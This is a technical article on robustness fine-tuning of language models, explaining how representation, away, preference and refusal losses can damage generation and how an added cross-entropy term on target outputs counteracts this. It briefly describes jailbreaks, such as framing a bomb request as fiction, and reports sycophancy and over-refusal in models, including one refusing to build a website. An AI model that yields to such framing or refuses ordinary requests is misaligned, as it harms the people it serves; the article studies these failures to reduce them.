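# Preserving generation quality in robustness fine-tuning with a cross-entropy term on target outputs

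## Cross-entropy training, robustness and generation quality

Robustness fine-tuning is extra training meant to keep a language model's behaviour good when someone rewords the prompt, fills it with typos, adds a misleading hint or deliberately attacks the model. Many of the training objectives used for this also make the model's outputs worse. It may write incoherent sentences, make more mathematical errors or refuse harmless requests. A common countermeasure is to add a second objective, the cross-entropy loss with which the model first learned to write, now computed on responses the developers want it to give. The idea is about a decade old and takes little compute, but it is less clear how much it protects the model's outputs, and against what.

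### How a model scores a response

A language model takes in a text and puts out a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. To generate, a program picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The same machinery can score a text that somebody else wrote. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, set out, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. For a response $y$ of $n$ tokens to a prompt $x$:

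$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This product shrinks as the text gets longer, so training uses the average negative logarithm instead:

$$L_{\text{CE}} = \frac{-\log p(y_1 \mid x) - \log p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) - \dots - \log p(y_n \mid x, y_{<n})}{n}$$

The cross-entropy loss, also known as negative log-likelihood, is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model assigns to the target tokens. Suppose the prompt is a question about the capital of France and the target answer has three tokens, "It is Paris". The model assigns "It" a probability of 0.5, then "is" 0.8, then "Paris" 0.25, so the whole answer has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1. The three negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39, and the loss is their average, 0.77. If training raises the probability of "Paris" to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.54. If "Paris" had started at 0.001, the loss would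 have been 2.61, because a single very improbable token raises the average sharply. The loss reaches zero only when every token has probability 1.

In this kind of training, called teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, even where it would have chosen different ones. The loss therefore measures how well the model continues a good text, but not how well it recovers from its own mistakes. Researchers call this gap exposure bias.

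Developers usually build a chat model in stages. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy on enormous amounts of text. Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, minimises it on instructions paired with correct responses. Preference alignment then uses pairs of responses in which one is marked as better, usually by a person. Jurafsky and Martin at first use "fine-tuning" only for further cross-entropy training on new data. Here, as in work on robustness, it means further training of an existing model under any loss.

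### Three kinds of robustness

The least demanding form of robustness is to rewording and typos. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers, and recorded the worst drop in accuracy within each family of alterations. Typos and spacing errors lowered accuracy by about 6.5 points on average for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 9.3 for GPT-5 (August 2025 version, minimal reasoning). Stray characters around the prompt lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, by 21.6 points. Paraphrases did much less harm to most models, though GPT-5 still lost 5.7 points. Another language model wrote the paraphrases, and they may have done less harm because its tidy wording made the questions easier.

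Models must also be robust to misleading cues, especially a user's stated opinion. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who says they like answer A, which is 5, before asking what 2 + 2 is. Choosing A to agree with the user is sycophancy. The usual test, as *Position* (2026) describes it, keeps the task fixed, varies only the stated preference, and measures how much the answer changes. In one such test by Irpan and colleagues, the small model Gemma 2 2B avoided sycophancy only 49% of the time.

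Adversarial prompts, or jailbreaks, are designed to get a harmful response from a model. A model may refuse a plain request for help building a bomb but comply when the same request is presented as realistic fiction. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of such prompts that get a harmful response. One defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks during training and teach the model to withstand them.

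Irpan and colleagues treat sycophancy and jailbreaks as one problem, in which the model should respond to a wrapped prompt as it would to the clean one. This simplifies the problem, but the desired responses still differ in a way that matters for generation quality, because a model learning to resist jailbreaks trains on many refusals, while one learning to ignore typos or opinions trains on ordinary answers.

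### The general objective

Most of the methods at issue fit one formula:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{robust}} + w \cdot L_{\text{CE}}(\text{target outputs})$$

Depending on its form, the robustness loss may be small when the model's internal activations for two wordings of a request are nearly the same, when a harmful response has low probability, or when a preferred response is more probable than a rejected one. A model can meet any of these conditions and still be unable to write a good paragraph.

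The second part, the likelihood term, is small when the model gives high probability, token by token, to particular written responses called target outputs. These can be refusals of harmful requests, correct answers to reworded questions, or good answers to everyday prompts that the developers mix in to retain normal behaviour (utility data). The weight $w$ sets how much this term counts relative to the first part. If $w$ is zero, nothing in the formula directly protects the model's writing, and if it is very high, the procedure is close to plain supervised fine-tuning.

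*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) used an early version of this sum for pretrained language models. It minimised the task loss plus a weighted penalty equal to the largest change in the model's output that any tiny change to the input could cause. The weight is on the penalty rather than the task loss, but only the ratio between the two determines which model minimises the sum. A bigger difference is that *SMART* tested its method on classification and regression, where the task loss covers everything the model has to do. For a model that writes free text, the target outputs are only a small sample of what it should still be able to do.

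*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, combines refusal training on 5,000 harmful prompts with training on 4,500 everyday instructions and 200 harmless prompts that look harmful. A weight controls the trade-off between safety and usefulness, and a value of 1 worked best in that paper.

### Four ways generation gets worse

"Generation quality" means how fluent, relevant and useful a model's free-form text is. A decline can appear as broken or repetitive text, lost knowledge or reasoning ability, reduced variety, or over-refusal. Any of these can occur without the others, so a test that detects one may miss the rest.

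Broken or repetitive text is the easiest to see: sentences that stop halfway, loops, strings of stray punctuation.

A model can lose knowledge or reasoning ability and still write well. *Safety Tax* (2025) studied safety training on direct refusals in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Accuracy on reasoning benchmarks fell by 15.2 points in one model and 14.6 in another. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the same model before safety training, or zero if performance holds or improves. This kind of refusal training already uses cross-entropy on target outputs, so including such a term does not guarantee that reasoning is preserved. The choice of outputs also matters. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the damage to reasoning correlates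 with how far the safety data are from what the model itself would have written.

Reduced variety is visible only when a model answers the same prompt several times. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 responses per prompt from successive versions of the open model Olmo 3, on 15 tasks, and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. One fully trained line of the model kept 38% of the base model's diversity and another kept 34%. In the first, supervised fine-tuning alone had removed 62%. This stage also used cross-entropy training, on reasoning traces from just two teacher models. Versions trained with reinforcement learning alone, without supervised fine-tuning or preference training, kept 93%.

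Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so not all of the loss is bad. But on a test of following exact instructions, 83% of the decline remained when Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct responses. Rating responses one at a time can miss the loss of variety. In story writing, the two lines beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons, but their stories became much more alike. In one of the lines, the vocabulary became more varied while the meanings became more similar.

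*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes over-refusal as refusal that spreads from harmful prompts to harmless ones. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace it to the training data. Harmful prompts also contain harmless wording, and the model learns to treat both the harmful and the harmless wording as triggers for refusal. If many of the harmful examples opened with "how do I make", the model could refuse to answer "how do I make bread?"

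*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 models and found over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%. In one example, Llama 3 8B refused to build a website because the content would be "debatable". Over-refusal had almost no correlation with the rate of complying with harmful requests (r = −0.03), so models that refused more were no safer overall. However, the audit compared finished models from different developers, and increasing refusal training on a single model may still involve a trade-off.

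### Early mixed objectives in translation and summarisation

The likelihood term is older than the robustness methods that now use it. In the mid-2010s, translation and summarisation researchers wanted to train on the scores used to judge whole outputs, chiefly BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries. Both count overlaps in wording with a human reference text. Cross-entropy works token by token and does not optimise these scores directly, so researchers turned to losses on entire sequences, often through reinforcement learning, but kept some maximum-likelihood training (cross-entropy on the reference text).

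*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) added a cross-entropy term with a weight of 0.017 to its reinforcement learning objective to stabilise training. For English to French, refining an ensemble of eight models with this combined objective raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16. Human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6, averaged 4.46 before refinement and 4.44 after. Google's researchers doubted that the higher BLEU score meant better translations and left the refinement out of their experiments on production data.

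The clearest early evidence for the likelihood part comes from Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. They first trained a news summariser by maximum likelihood. From that starting point they trained one version with reinforcement learning alone and another with a mixture:

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{ML}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9984$$

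The reinforcement part samples a summary and compares its ROUGE score with that of the summary the model produces by taking the most likely token at each step. Training raises the sample's probability if it scores higher and reduces it if it scores lower. Because γ also corrects for the different sizes of the two losses, the weight of 0.0016 on likelihood is not necessarily negligible. For summaries of 100 articles, five human raters scored each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written it.

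| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The reinforcement-only model had the best ROUGE scores in this comparison but was by far the least readable. One of its summaries contains the run "Button has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain. Lewis Hamilton has." and ends in isolated full stops. That summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the mixed model's coherent version scored 44.0. The reinforcement-only model started as the fluent likelihood model, so it lost its fluency during reinforcement training. Its readability score was nearly three points below the mixed model's, a gap that is probably too large to be noise. The mixed model's lead of 0.28 over plain maximum likelihood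 could be noise, since Paulus and colleagues give no margins of error.

*Pretraining-Based Natural Language Generation for Text Summarization* (2019) also combines the same two objectives, keeping the likelihood objective for readability.

Models trained without the likelihood term sometimes still produced good output. *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2017) compared losses on German-to-English translation. A token-level loss alone reached 32.21 BLEU, a sequence-level loss alone 32.45, and a weighted mixture 32.85. The mixture scored best, but by less than half a point, and the sequence-level loss alone did no harm that BLEU could detect. However, the sequence-level losses compared a handful of candidate translations with one another. When the reference translation was among them, the model could learn to give low probability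 to nearly everything while keeping the reference slightly more probable, and its own translations then became very poor.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BRIO*, applied the mixture from Edunov and colleagues to a contrastive loss that trains a summariser to rank better summaries above worse ones. They stated that a model trained on the ranking loss alone can no longer generate, and added cross-entropy to preserve that ability. They did not measure this failure, because they scored the ranking-only model only on how well it selected among summaries written by another model. When they varied the balance between the two losses, ROUGE-1 rose from 44.29 without the ranking loss to 47.78 when its weight was 100 times that of cross-entropy, then fell to 46.83 at 1,000 times. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, cited *BRIO* when they added cross-entropy to a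 loss meant to make a chat model robust to reworded instructions, also with the stated aim of preserving generation.

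## Why a robustness loss can damage generation

A model can satisfy a robustness loss and still write badly. How this happens depends on the form of the loss, and the last step of the model's computation explains much of it.

At each position in a text the model computes an activation vector $h$, usually thousands of numbers long, which carries what the model has worked out from the text so far. Each token $i$ in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, its unembedding $w_i$. The inner product of the two is the token's logit, $z_i = \langle w_i, h \rangle$, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

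$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

All tokens share the denominator, so a token can lose probability even while its own logit rises, if another logit rises more.

### Representation losses

A representation loss acts on activations and leaves the output tokens out of account. The simplest one takes a clean prompt $x$ and an altered version $\tilde{x}$, and penalises the distance between their activations:

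$$L_{\text{rep}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x) - h(\tilde{x}) \rVert^2$$

The robustness loss is meant to produce a model whose activations don't change when the text contains a typo. But the loss is also exactly zero for a model that has the same activation $c$ for every text. The logits of such a model are always $\langle w_i, c \rangle$, so it gives the same next-token probabilities after "The capital of France is" as after "Preheat the oven to". Always picking the most likely token would then repeat a single token forever, and sampling would produce incoherent text because each token is drawn without regard to the preceding ones.

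The loss also permits damage milder than total collapse. Adding the same vector $v$ to every activation leaves $L_{\text{rep}}$ unchanged, because the difference between the two activations stays the same, but it shifts every logit by $\langle w_i, v \rangle$. Halving every activation cuts the loss to a quarter. If nothing rescales the activations afterwards, the logits halve too, and a distribution of (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) flattens to about (0.38, 0.29, 0.21, 0.12), so the model samples the least likely of the four tokens more than twice as often. Most current models prevent this particular problem by normalising the length of $h$ before the output layer. A partial collapse may be harder to notice. The questions "What is the dose for adults?" and "What is the dose for children?" differ by one word, as many paraphrases do. A loss that teaches the model to ignore small changes in wording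 can also make the activations for these two questions similar, so that the model answers one of them fluently but wrongly.

These failures are not inevitable. Training starts from a working model and usually takes small steps, so it may find a good solution nearby before it gets near a collapsed one. Developers can also hold the clean activations fixed, for instance by computing them with a frozen copy of the original model. The targets then differ from prompt to prompt, so a constant activation no longer brings the loss to zero. Even so, squared distance treats errors of the same length equally, whatever their direction, while the output depends heavily on direction through the inner products with the unembeddings. A small remaining loss can therefore accompany either a negligible or a noticeable change in the text. Some representation losses instead push the activations for harmful prompts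 away from their original position. These losses constrain the activations even less, because any distant point satisfies them.

This family is therefore likely to cause broken text where the collapse is severe and loss of knowledge where it is partial. It can also cause over-refusal if harmless prompts end up with activations close to those of harmful ones.

### Away losses

An away loss lowers the probability of a response $y^-$ that the model should not give. The simplest form is the log-probability, $L_{\text{away}} = \log p(y^- \mid x)$, which training minimizes. Cross-entropy on a good response cannot fall below zero, which it reaches when the response has probability 1, but the away loss has no lower bound. It is −4.6 when the harmful response has a probability of one in a hundred and −27.6 at one in a trillion, and it can keep falling long after the model has stopped producing the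 response. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an objective also doesn't specify what the model should write instead.

The softmax settles where the probability goes. For a penalised token $k$,

$$\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial z_i} = \mathbb{1}[i = k] - p_i$$

where $\mathbb{1}[i=k]$ is 1 for the penalised token and 0 for every other. Training on the away loss moves against this gradient. With step size $\eta$, the penalised token's logit falls by $\eta(1 - p_k)$, and every other token's logit rises by $\eta p_i$, in proportion to the probability it already has. The table works this out for four tokens, with token 2 penalised and a step size of 1.

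| Token | Before | First change in logit | After one step | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 2 (penalised) | 0.30 | −0.70 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Token 1's probability rises by 0.19 in the first step, slightly more than token 2's falls. Tokens 3 and 4 also become a little less likely, although the loss doesn't penalise them and their logits rise, because token 1's logit rises more. After three steps, token 1 has almost all the probability.

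The effect depends heavily on which token the loss penalises. Penalising token 1, the most probable token, gives about (0.32, 0.43, 0.19, 0.06) after one step, and all three alternatives gain probability. Penalising token 4, which was already improbable, gives (0.58, 0.28, 0.12, 0.01). Token 4 had little probability to lose, so most of what token 1 gains comes from tokens 2 and 3, which may have been good choices.

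Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the squeezing effect. They proved that, for a softmax classifier, one such step always lowers the probability of the penalised option and always raises that of the most probable other option. They also showed that the probabilities of the remaining options tend to fall when the distribution is sharply peaked, as a trained language model's usually is, and that the effect is worse when the penalised option was already unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced the effect in a softmax without a neural network, so it does not depend on anything specific to language.

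Unlike cross-entropy, an away loss also pushes harder as it succeeds. *As Simple as Fine-tuning* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares the two. When cross-entropy raises a token's probability $p$, the push on its logit is $1-p$, which fades as the token becomes likely. An away loss pushes with the same strength in the opposite direction, so its push grows as the token becomes unlikely. In the example, it starts at 0.70 and approaches 1. The paper attributes to this the collapse of models trained on the plain sum of a cross-entropy loss on good responses and an away loss on bad ones. Some adversarial training methods therefore switch the away loss off once the harmful response is improbable enough.

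The predicted damage is repetitive or broken text and less variety, because probability concentrates on the tokens the model already favoured at each position. Harmful responses also consist largely of ordinary words, so an away loss on a whole response penalises "the" and "then" along with the dangerous details. Because the model uses the same parameters for all its text, some of that penalty's effect can carry over to harmless writing.

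### Preference losses and likelihood displacement

A preference loss compares two responses to the same prompt, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. The best-known is direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ comes from a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a scale, often 0.1. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it does not change if training makes both responses a million times less probable. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking DPO* that driving the rejected response's probability towards zero is enough to minimise the loss, whatever probability the preferred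 response keeps.

*MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which DPO sharply lowered the probability of a correct, preferred answer. The prompt is a question about how long a printer takes to print 200 pages at 17 pages a minute. Both responses correctly answer 12 minutes, and a reward model scores them 0.95 and 0.91. After DPO, the log-probability of the rejected answer fell from −43.4 to −443.2, and that of the preferred answer fell from −14.3 to −121.5. The gap between them widened more than tenfold, which lowers the loss, but the preferred answer became less probable by a factor of more than 10⁴⁶.

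DPO's gradient carries a weight that limits updates by shrinking as the gap grows. Mao and colleagues argue that this limit fails on nearly identical pairs, because their gap stays small. Such pairs are common in mathematics, where a right and a wrong solution may differ in one token. With $\beta$ at 0.1, for example, a gap that has grown by 1.2 lowers the weight only from 0.50 to 0.47. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, finds that the weight often limits updates too little in a different case, when the rejected response was improbable from the start.

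Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement when the preferred responses become less probable on average while the preference loss improves. Since DPO explicitly pushes the preferred response up, this needs an explanation. Write $g^+$ and $g^-$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. For a small step,

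$$\Delta \log p(y^+ \mid x) \approx \eta \left( \lVert g^+ \rVert^2 - \langle g^+, g^- \rangle \right)$$

Raising the preferred response's probability and lowering the rejected one's are parts of the same update. The second part also lowers the preferred response's probability, to the extent that both responses depend on the same parameters in the same way. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this gradient entanglement. The bracket can be negative only when parameters are shared. If training could set every token's logit independently, the bracket for two one-token responses would equal $1 - p(y^+) + p(y^-)$, which is positive, so displacement could not occur.

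A toy model with three tokens shows how a robustness loss can damage generation. The unembeddings are (−1, 1) for "No", (−2, 0) for "Never" and (1, 0) for "Yes", so the first coordinate separates negative words from affirmative ones. The activation starts at (0, 3), which gives "No" a probability of 0.91. The model is then trained to prefer "No" to "Never" by moving only the activation. The softmax denominators cancel, so each step follows the difference between the two unembeddings, (1, 1). Adding this vector to the activation raises the logit of "Yes" by 1, lowers that of "Never" by 2 and leaves that of "No" unchanged. After it has been added four times, the probability of "No" has fallen to 0.27 and that of "Yes" has risen to 0.73, even though the preference loss improved at every step. "No" and "Never" are both on the negative side of the first coordinate, but "Never" is further from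 "Yes", so moving the activation away from "Never" also moved it towards "Yes".

Razin and colleagues observed the same thing in real models, training on one prompt at a time with one-token answers. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. They call this shift catastrophic because probability moved to an answer with the opposite meaning. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to variants such as lowercase "yes", which they call benign.

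For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts displacement from the activations. If $H^+$ is the sum of the activations along the preferred response and $H^-$ the sum along the rejected one, the score is

$$\langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

This score has the same form as the bracketed expression above, but with the opposite sign. In tests on subsets of 512 preference pairs, higher scores went with larger falls in the log-probability of the preferred responses in every model. For the lowest-scoring pairs, that log-probability rose. The edit distance between the two responses did not predict displacement.

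Safety training produces many high-scoring pairs. Razin and colleagues had two chat models answer each harmful prompt twice, then trained them with DPO to prefer the better answer. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the training mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal over another. Although the training was meant to make the models more robust, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell similarly on the test prompts.

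### Squeezing during preference training

Squeezing can cause displacement of the preferred response. Where the preferred and rejected responses share the same preceding text, the upward push on the preferred response largely cancels the side effects of the downward push on the rejected one. Once the responses diverge, their preceding texts differ, and only the downward push applies directly along the rejected response. Ren and Sutherland argue that squeezing dominates there.

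To test this, they ran DPO on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and tracked the log-probability of many kinds of text, including paraphrases of both responses and answers to other questions. All of these fell. The lost probability moved to the model's most likely token at each position, and the log-probability of the sequence of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. Such a sequence need not form a sensible sentence. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), includes two outputs from models after DPO. One starts as advice on calf exercises and ends by repeating "What if it makes you warried?" until it breaks off.

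A further experiment by Ren and Sutherland comes closer to showing that squeezing causes the harm. Before DPO, they trained one copy of the model on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones. This made the rejected responses more probable, so that lowering their probability during DPO would cause less squeezing. At that stage, two AI judges preferred this copy's answers to the ordinary model's in about 47% of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, one judge preferred them in 69% and the other in 60%. These figures probably understate the benefit, because the comparisons left out degenerate outputs, which Ren and Sutherland found were less common in the modified model.

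The result also implies that the source of the rejected responses matters. A model tends to assign high probability to on-policy responses, which it has just generated itself. Penalising them resembles penalising token 1 in the four-token example, where the alternatives share the gain. Penalising responses from another model or a human writer is more like penalising token 4. On-policy training does not rule out squeezing, because a sampled response can contain individual tokens that were improbable. *SPS* (2026) describes squeezing in reinforcement learning on a model's own answers, where pushing down an improbable token barely changes that token and lowers nearly all the others.

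Wang and colleagues dispute how far the one-step analysis applies. They used the final model's own responses to represent the outcome of training, and measured at earlier checkpoints whether the downward part of the loss pushed the model towards those responses. Under a purely negative loss, it did so throughout training. Under DPO, on prompts like those in training, most of the push towards the final responses came from the upward part, and the downward part had no clear effect of this kind. On somewhat different prompts, the downward part at first pushed away from the final responses and only later towards them. The squeezing argument is therefore strongest for away losses used alone. For preference losses, the interaction of the two pushes over thousands of steps also matters, and no one has a full theory of it.

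If a preference loss does cause squeezing, the model's output should show the same repetition and loss of variety as under an away loss. Training on pairs of nearly identical mathematical solutions can also harm reasoning, because the steps of the correct solution lose probability along with the error in the wrong one.

### When a falling likelihood is harmless

A preferred response can also become less probable for an innocent reason. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that some decline is to be expected. Developers commonly fine-tune a model on the preferred responses first and use the result as the frozen reference for DPO. The preferred responses are then roughly what the reference model would write. For text drawn from the reference, the average change in log-probability is

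$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\text{KL}(p_{\text{ref}} \,\Vert\, p)$$

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It depends on their order, but it is never negative, and it is zero only if they are identical. So any difference between the model and the reference lowers the average.

Suppose the reference model gives two acceptable answers a probability of 0.5 each, and training shifts this to 0.9 and 0.1 because people prefer the first. The log-probability of the first answer rises by 0.59 and that of the second falls by 1.61, so the average falls by 0.51 even though training has worked as intended. In line with this argument, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO made both preferred and rejected summaries less probable when they had first fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter model.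 Without that fine-tuning, the preferred summaries stayed above their starting level.

The argument explains the direction of the change but not its size. It also concerns an average over everything the reference model might write, so the probability of any particular good answer need not fall, and it doesn't explain where the probability goes. Rafailov and colleagues themselves warn that DPO moves probability from all the data to "extrapolated responses", which could cause overfitting.

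Whether a decline in the preferred response's probability is harmful depends on which text becomes more probable instead. If the model has found other ways to say the same thing, paraphrases of the preferred response should become more probable. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, the paraphrases lost probability faster than the preferred response itself, which is evidence against that explanation there. The same training still improved the typical answer, although it made some answers unreadable. After four epochs, the judges preferred those models' answers to the ones from before DPO in 67% and 64% of comparisons, again leaving out degenerate outputs.

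The preferred response's log-probability alone cannot show whether its decline is harmless. Testing paraphrases covers only the alternatives a researcher thinks of, so a better test is to sample from the model before and after training. If the decline is harmless, the new samples are as good as the old ones and about as varied as the task calls for, and the model still refuses the prompts it refused before. Repetition, a sharp rise in the probability of the model's top choices, or answers with the opposite meaning suggest a harmful decline.

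### Toward losses with one fixed refusal

A toward loss raises the probability of a safe response to a harmful prompt. It is ordinary cross-entropy, so it has a floor at zero and its push fades as the response becomes likely. Squeezing and runaway growth are therefore not the main worry. The trouble comes from using the same refusal $r$, say "Sorry, I can't help with that", for every harmful prompt:

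$$L_{\text{toward}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{harmful}}\left[\log p(r \mid x)\right]$$

A model that gives this answer to every prompt has a loss of zero, and so does a model that recognises harm perfectly, because the formula contains no harmless prompts to tell the two apart.

The indiscriminate solution may also be easier to reach. Suppose a model begins its answer with "Sorry" on 30% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones. Raising the logit of "Sorry" by 4 in all contexts increases these figures to 96% and 36%. The toward loss on that token drops from 1.20 to 0.04, close to zero, even though more than a third of answers to harmless prompts now begin with an apology. The model could avoid this by learning to distinguish a question about making a bomb from one about making a bath bomb, but that requires a more specific change to the model. The refusal triggers found by Xue, Qi and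 colleagues are an intermediate case, in which the model associates refusal with harmless phrases that happen to be common in harmful prompts.

The main predicted effects are therefore over-refusal and less varied output wherever the model gives the fixed sentence instead of its usual response. Reasoning can also suffer if the target is an immediate refusal, because this trains the model to answer without reasoning first.

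A toward loss is already a cross-entropy loss on target outputs, like the loss developers add to protect generation, but it doesn't protect harmless answers because its targets include none. Once training includes a harmless prompt with a good answer, raising the logit of "Sorry" everywhere increases the loss on that answer. In the example, the probability left for all other opening tokens on such a prompt falls from 99% to 64%, which raises the cross-entropy on the good answer's first token by 0.43.

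## What the added cross-entropy term does, and what has been proved about it

Suppose model A assigns a probability of 0.5 to the preferred response to a prompt and 0.05 to the rejected response, while model B assigns them 0.005 and 0.0005. The preferred response is ten times as probable as the rejected one in both models, so the DPO loss is the same, even though model A produces the preferred response half the time and model B once in 200 attempts.

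The cross-entropy on the preferred response is 0.69 for model A and 5.30 for model B. A likelihood term of weight 0.2 adds 0.92 more to model B's loss than to model A's, so training can no longer drift from A to B without a penalty. Model B would have the lower total loss only if its robustness loss were more than 0.92 below model A's.

The term also rules out the collapsed solution of a representation loss. A collapsed model gives the same next-token probabilities in every context. These can at best match how often each token occurs in the target outputs, so the cross-entropy stays high. The term helps less with an away loss, which still has no lower bound. It counteracts that loss only where lowering the harmful response's probability also makes the target outputs less probable.

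### How the term changes an update

Let $s$ be the shrinking weight in DPO's gradient, which lies between 0 and 1. If the likelihood term has weight $w$ and uses the summed log-probability of the preferred response, one small training step changes that log-probability by about

$$\eta\left[(\beta s + w)\,\lVert g^+ \rVert^2 - \beta s\,\langle g^+, g^- \rangle\right]$$

where $g^+$ and $g^-$ are again the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, $s$ is 0.5 and the inner product is three times $\lVert g^+ \rVert^2$. DPO alone then multiplies $\eta\lVert g^+ \rVert^2$ by −0.10, and the preferred response becomes less probable. With $w$ at 0.2 the factor is +0.10. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, a paper on learning from human feedback, put the difference this way: DPO's $\beta$ changes only the size of the update for each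 pair, while the likelihood term changes its direction.

The cross-entropy term needs a large enough weight to keep the target output likely. In the toy model with the tokens "No", "Never" and "Yes", four steps of preference training alone leave "No" with a probability of 0.27. If each step also includes a cross-entropy term on "No" with a weight of 1, the probability is 0.80 after four steps and stays there, because the pull toward "No" strengthens as "Yes" gains probability. With a weight of 0.2, the probability is 0.45 after four steps and keeps falling. The toy model is harsher than DPO in one respect, because its preference push never weakens.

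In DPO that push can also fade too early. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with $\beta$ at 1 in which the reference model's log-probability is 3 lower for the preferred response than for the rejected one. Once training has narrowed this gap to 1, DPO's weight on the pair is down to 0.12, although the rejected response is still more probable. On a common preference dataset, even the best of their three reference models gave the rejected response the higher probability in about 45% of pairs. Their method ignores the reference on such pairs. A likelihood term would also keep pushing there, because its strength depends only on how probable the preferred response already is.

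### A pull toward whoever wrote the targets

Let $q$ be the distribution from which the target outputs come: a person, another model, or the original model before robustness training. Adding and subtracting $\log q$ splits the cross-entropy on whole responses in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[-\log p(y \mid x)\right] = H(q) + \text{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures how varied the author's responses are. It does not depend on the model being trained, so lowering the cross-entropy lowers the KL divergence from the author to the model. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) use this identity in *Retaining by Doing* to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

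If the original model wrote the targets, the term keeps the new model close to its old behaviour. In the earlier example, training shifts the probabilities of two acceptable answers from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, which raises the cross-entropy from 0.69 (the entropy) to 1.20. The term penalizes this shift even though people prefer the first answer. If someone else wrote the targets, the term pulls the new model toward that author's answers and possibly away from what the original model did well.

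Developers rarely have many responses to each prompt. With only one, the cross-entropy is lowest when that response has probability 1, even if its author could have written something else. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) works through an example with four tokens whose probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, where the third is the target. A training step raises the target's logit in proportion to 0.8 and lowers the others in proportion to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. If the target text is "I like coffee", training therefore also lowers the logit of "tea", and it keeps doing so until "coffee" has probability 1.

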